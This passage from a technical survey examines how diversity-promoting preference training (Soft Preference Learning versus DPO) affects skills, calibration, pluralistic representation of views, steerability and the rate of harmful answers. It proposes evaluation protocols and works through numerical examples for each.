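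Some of the loss may be recoverable. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes "spurious forgetting", in which a model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it properly to the task. An easy test is to add a few worked examples to the prompt and see whether the score recovers, which would show that the model still has the knowledge.

### Whether keeping variety also keeps skills

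Variety and skill can change independently. A model that chose every token uniformly at random would have the highest possible entropy but no skills. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan distinguish between forgetting in which an old behaviour loses all its probability and forgetting in which it remains but becomes distorted. An entropy bonus works against the first kind by keeping probability on many answers, but it does nothing to stop the second.

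Raising α in SPL weakens one safeguard against losing ability, because it flattens what the reference model had learned, including useful knowledge. This seems to do little harm at modest settings, since accuracy on MMLU and TruthfulQA held up. However, both tests are multiple-choice, and Slocum and colleagues did not test skills such as working in other languages or with long documents, so a loss there could go unnoticed.

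*The Choice of Divergence* provides the best evidence that one method can preserve both problem-solving and general ability. Its rehearsal method maintained the model's mathematical ability while the model learned to write queries. DARLING improved first-attempt accuracy and pass@128 on competition mathematics, but this doesn't show that the model kept skills it wasn't being trained on.

### A minimum set of tests

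A developer should run the same tests on the starting model, an ordinary DPO model and the model trained to give more varied outputs. On 200 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so detecting small differences requires more problems or repeated training runs.

1. Measure one-attempt accuracy at the sampling settings that users will get, averaged over several answers to each problem.
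2. Measure pass@k at several values of k, up to the largest number of attempts the application can afford. Report easy and hard problems separately, and use a model outside the comparison to sort them. If the starting model did the sorting, its bad luck on some problems would put them in the hard group and make later models look better.
3. Take a majority vote over the same answers. If pass@k rises and the vote doesn't, the extra variety is useful only with a reliable checker.
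4. Calculate ECE and the Brier score on factual questions. Include the DPO model at a token temperature fitted on separate questions, since that costs almost nothing.
5. Run general benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, programming, instruction following, other languages and long documents. Report each score, along with the number of questions the model gained and lost.

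## Testing which viewpoints are represented and whether the model stays safe

Tests of accuracy and general skills don't measure whose opinions a model expresses or whether its more varied answers include harmful ones. Both depend on how training treats answers that only a minority of raters preferred. Making those answers more likely can restore a neglected political view, but it can also restore a rater's mistake or dangerous advice.

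### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to represent people who disagree. An Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable view in one response. A view is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population holds it, though a developer can exclude views for safety. A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular view when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. The table applies these definitions to the survey question on income inequality.

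| Kind | Desired behaviour | What to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | One answer explains all four policies | Share of the reasonable views that the answer includes | Weak positions may get equal standing |
| Steerable | The model argues for a basic income when asked to | How faithfully the answer reflects the requested view | Deciding which views to allow, and avoiding stereotypes |
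| Distributional | 55% of answers choose the minimum wage, 20% education, and so on | Distance between the model's shares and the population's | Choosing the population |

These aims can conflict. A model that writes the same balanced essay every time covers all the views, but its answers don't vary. Training that rewards entropy, such as Soft Preference Learning (SPL), serves the distributional aim most directly, because at α = 1 its target is the share of raters who favour each view. The raters may not resemble the public, so if 80% of them favour a policy that only half the public supports, the target is still 80%.

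### The price of answering in proportion

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% prefer B. A model that always gives A matches a randomly chosen person's preference 80% of the time. A model that gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time matches it only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. People who prefer B now get it 20% of the time instead of never, but average agreement falls because four times as many people prefer A, and they now get it 80% of the time instead of always.

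Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how one weighs people's interests. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of welfare functions that range from the average benefit to the benefit of the worst-off person, with the geometric mean in between. In the table, each person's benefit is their chance of getting the answer they prefer.

| Policy | Average | Geometric mean | Worst-off person |
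|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| SPL at α = 0.4, neutral reference model (97/3) | 78% | 48% | 3% |
| In proportion (80/20) | 68% | 61% | 20% |
| Even split (50/50) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The geometric mean multiplies everyone's benefits together, so it drops to zero if anyone gets nothing. An 80/20 mixture gives the highest geometric mean. Someone who cares only about the worst-off person would choose 50/50 instead, so proportional answers aren't necessarily the fairest.

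Always giving A makes the most sense when a user asks once, needs one usable answer and has stated no preferences. Proportional answers make the most sense when the overall mixture matters, as in a simulated opinion survey or an assistant that informs millions of people. They also help a user who can ask again. Someone who prefers B has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once in five proportional answers, and no chance if the model always gives A.

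When the model can find out what the user wants, steering is better than either policy because a steerable model could satisfy everyone. If there is room for a longer answer, the model can also avoid the choice by presenting both views.

### Real disagreement and rater error

The comparison assumes that the 20% actually prefer the answer they chose. Suppose instead that everyone would prefer A on reflection, but raters pick the wrong answer 20% of the time. The labels would still split 80/20. Because entropy preserves errors as well as minority opinions, the model at α = 1 would give the worse answer one time in five without representing anyone better.

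The 37% disagreement rate in HH-RLHF isn't enough to tell how much of the disagreement is real and how much is rater error. If it is the chance that two raters disagree, raters could be splitting about 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair of answers, in which case every pair has a clear favourite and errors could account for the minority. The rate would be the same if raters agreed completely on 26% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, so that most pairs had no favourite.

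The majority-vote effect that Slocum and colleagues describe would remove much of the noise at a moderate α. With a 75.5/24.5 split and a neutral reference model, the less popular answer would appear 24.5% of the time at α = 1, about 6% at α = 0.4 and 0.4% at α = 0.2. This is good if the minority labels were mistakes, but if they were sincere, it removes most of a real minority's representation. Slocum and colleagues suggest noise only as a possible reason why quality falls at high α, and they don't test this by varying the amount of noise.

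Asking raters the same question twice would help to separate slips from real differences in preference. For example, if raters reverse their own choices on 18% of repeated pairs and slips are independent, each label has a 10% chance of being a slip, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Two different raters who disagree on 37% of pairs would then have different preferences on about 30%. This calculation isn't possible with only one label per pair.

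Even error-free labels can give the wrong proportions if different groups rank the answers differently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) study this kind of problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*, which focuses on hidden context, meaning influences on a rater's choice that the data don't record. According to Slocum and colleagues, the paper treats fitting a reward model as a form of Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals it beats on each voter's list.

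Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. On average, raters place B above 1.45 of the other answers and A above 1.10, so B wins even though most raters put A first. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of each of the three pairwise comparisons gives the following shares at α = 1 with a neutral reference model.

| Answer | Raters who rank it first | Model's answers at α = 1 |
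|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 33% |
| B | 45% | 55% |
| C | 0% | 12% |

The model gives C in about one in eight answers, although C is nobody's first choice. The proof of proportional representation doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that one set of scores describes everyone's preferences. To correct the shares, the developer would need to know who made each choice. Sorensen and colleagues suggest modelling each rater's preferences separately, or grouping raters by characteristics such as nationality when there is too little data on each one.

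The amount of data also limits how many values a model can learn. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses how DPO's generalisation after a limited number of training steps depends on the diversity of values and the number of examples. Its error bound shows that a wide set of values is difficult to learn. A dataset of 10,000 pairs provides 1,000 examples for each of ten values but only 20 for each of 500, and raising α does not add examples.

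### A spread of opinions is not representation

Slocum and colleagues tested SPL on 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online questionnaire about economic and social issues. Each model wrote 32 open-ended responses to each statement, and GPT-4o mini scored every response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The researchers then calculated the standard deviation of each model's scores on each statement. On the median statement, SPL at a global temperature of 2 and DPO at a token temperature of 1.4 had similar standard deviations, both higher than ordinary DPO's, but SPL's text was more coherent.

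The printed examples show that the score can be misleading. In response to the statement that class divides people more than nationality does, the DPO model at high temperature began sensibly and then broke down into fragments of words and code, but the judge still gave it a 4. The scale also has no midpoint, so the judge has to count a balanced answer as agreement or disagreement.

Like the collision ratio, the standard deviation doesn't measure whether a model expresses the views people hold. Suppose 70% of a population agrees with a statement (3) and 30% strongly disagrees (1). A model that disagrees (2) in 70% of its responses and strongly agrees (4) in the other 30% has the same standard deviation, 0.92, even though most of its responses disagree where most people agree. The political test supports the claim that SPL produces more varied opinions, but not that they include any particular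 group's view or include it in the right proportion.

Comparing whole distributions addresses this problem. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with those of people in Japan and the United States. They used Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match. The table gives some of the distances before and after alignment training.

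| Model | Japan, before | Japan, after | US, before | US, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Alignment training moved the Llama models further from both populations, but none of the models was close even before that training. The Japanese and American answers were only 0.26 apart, and every model was further than that from each population. Restoring the base model's variety would therefore not be enough to represent either country. The GPT-3 comparison is less reliable because Sorensen and colleagues couldn't confirm how OpenAI had trained the two versions.

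The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had already removed most of the variety in the model's answers on contested topics, so a developer should measure how far the model's answers are from the target population's at every checkpoint.

### Whether the model can still take another view

A model's usual answer matters less if users can change it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users lose that ability when a model is trained towards one view. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. Each question offers two actions that express opposite ends of one of six cultural values.

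For each value, they trained one copy of a model towards each end and tested each copy on questions not used in training. They counted a question as steerable only if the model chose the requested action under instructions for both ends. They also tested whether the model could identify which action matched a stated value, regardless of which action it would choose. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1 with SFT.

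| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After further recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable towards both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the action for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After training only on recognition questions, the narrowed model regained its steerability and mostly kept its one-sided default (last column), so the two can change independently. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, which may account for part of the recovery.

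The model kept more of its ability to take the untrained side than the multiple-choice results suggest. When it wrote free text, a judge rated how well it followed instructions to take that side, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full compliance. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model still argued for the requested view, but less firmly.

DPO had a similar effect on GPT-4.1 mini. With β in the usual notation (Dierking and colleagues use its inverse), more than 80% of questions remained steerable at β = 2, but fewer than 25% did at β = 0.05, a value within the normal range for DPO. The default answers were almost completely one-sided at both settings, so a developer who looked only at them would miss this difference.

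They also trained reward models on mixed labels and used them for RLHF with Llama-3.1. Reversing the labels on a random 25% of training questions had little effect. At the weakest KL penalty, the policy chose the majority side on 93% of questions, compared with 92% when all the labels agreed and 70% when 45% were reversed. Because the reversed questions were random, the simulated minorities hold no consistent view, and their labels look just like rater error.

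The reward models' scores are another reason for caution about relying on α = 1, because on attitudes to authority they understated the majorities in the training labels. When every label favoured deference, the median gap between the two answers' scores was 0.42, which predicts a majority of only 60% under the Bradley–Terry model. When 75% of labels favoured deference, the gap was 0.23, which predicts 56%. The gaps are probably small because each reward model was trained for only six or seven steps. A developer who wants proportional answers should first check the reward model's predicted shares against ratings not used in training.

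Testing a model on the views of actual groups shows whose view is missing, which a standard deviation cannot do. Dierking and colleagues selected 719 political questions from Pew surveys on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans took opposite sides. Before further training, the model gave the liberal group's position on 82% of the held-out questions and could be steered towards both groups on only 46%. After SFT towards one group, it gave that group's position on 93% and could be steered towards both on 31%.

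Other work points to the same loss outside controlled experiments. According to Dierking and colleagues, *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a wide range of tasks. The paper proposes a different post-training procedure to improve both steerability and coverage of the range of answers.

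The controlled experiments didn't include SPL. A higher α should make the less favoured side more common in ordinary answers, but the model might still not follow an instruction to take that side. Developers should measure steerability separately by asking the model for each view they intend to support.

### Harmful answers that few raters chose

Training that protects minority preferences can also protect harmful answers. Suppose 2% of raters prefer a harmful answer to its safe alternative, by mistake or on purpose, and the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. The table shows SPL's target.

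| α | Harmful answers | Expected number in a million such requests | Chance of at least one in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (DPO at β = 0.1) | practically 0% | practically 0 | practically 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.006% | 60 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2% | 20,000 | 87% |

The last column matters because someone looking for a harmful answer can sample repeatedly, which helps them for the same reason it helps a user with a difficult mathematics problem.

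Earlier safety training provides less protection at a high α, because the formula raises the reference model's odds to the power β/α. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the harmful answer only once in 1,000 times, this power is 0.1 at α = 1, and the harmful share falls only from 2% to 1%. The number of harmful answers also matters. If there were 100, each with 2% support against the safe answer, and the reference model gave every answer, including the safe one, the same probability, the harmful answers would together make up two-thirds of the output at α = 1 and 0.6% at α = 0.4.

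These figures describe the training target, and a real model could be safer or less safe. Slocum and colleagues report no test of harmful output, although HH-RLHF contains pairs about harmlessness. Their average reward scores can't replace such a test, since a few dangerous answers among thousands would barely change an average. Ordinary DPO may not be a safe baseline either, since likelihood displacement can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests.

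A safety test needs many samples because failures may be rare. If none of n independent answers is harmful, a developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Sixteen answers to each of 500 prompts make 8,000 answers, which would rule out rates above roughly 0.04% if none were harmful. Ruling out rates above 0.006% would take about 50,000 answers. Answers to the same prompt aren't fully independent, so adding prompts is better than adding answers per prompt. The developer should run the same test on the reference model and an ordinary DPO model, and report both the overall rate and how many prompts produced at least one harmful answer.

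### Setting variety by type of prompt

If a developer uses a single α for every prompt, making opinions more varied also makes refusals less reliable. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model matched to a population will reproduce its common opinions even when they are harmful, and they suggest matching only the reasonable answers. For example, if 78% of people choose A, 20% choose B and 2% choose something harmful, the developer would exclude the harmful answer and aim for about 80% A and 20% B. They also note that random variation is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support.

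The SPL loss handles one preference pair at a time, so a developer could set α equal to β for pairs about safety or facts and use a higher α for stories and opinions. But all the pairs update the same parameters, so the developer would need to test whether a high α on stories affects refusals.

If each value of α had its own LoRA adapter, a classifier would have to choose one for each request, and its mistakes would limit how safe the system could be. If it sent 1% of risky requests to a version that answers harmfully 2% of the time, at least 0.02% of risky requests would get harmful answers. That is far below 2%, but more than three times the 0.006% from using α = 0.4 for every request.

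Dierking and colleagues propose a method that controls the mixture of views directly, called stance-distribution matching. The developer specifies how often each view should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from that target. A language model first decides whether a prompt involves the chosen value, so the penalty doesn't apply to unrelated prompts. In the theoretical version, the optimal share of view s is proportional to

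p_RLHF(s)^(1 − a) · q(s)^a, with a = λ / (λ + β),

where p_RLHF is the view's share under ordinary RLHF, q is its target share and λ is the weight of the new penalty. Suppose ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1 gives the minority view once in a million answers, and the target is 20%. The minority view then gets 0.05% at λ = 0.1, 7% at λ = 1 and 18% at λ = 10.

The penalty changes only how often each view appears. Within a view, different answers keep the relative probabilities they have under ordinary RLHF. In theory this avoids SPL's main weakness, because a minority opinion can become more common without garbled or badly argued versions of it becoming more common too. It also lets the target come from a population survey instead of the raters' labels, though the developer still has to decide which views to include.

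The evidence so far comes from two small runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each run, a reward model pushed the answers on one cultural value towards one side, while the penalty spread out the answers on another value.

| Run | Default probability of the rewarded side | KL divergence from the target mixture on the other value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% to 97% | 0.58 to 0.24 |
| 2 | 82% to 91% | 1.12 to 0.67 |

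Both mixtures moved closer to their targets without matching them, and the same judge supplied the training signal and measured the result. To save samples, Dierking and colleagues matched the mixture across all relevant prompts together, not for each prompt. A model could therefore meet the target while giving the same view every time it was asked a particular question, as long as different questions favoured different sides. Developers should also measure the mixture within each prompt.
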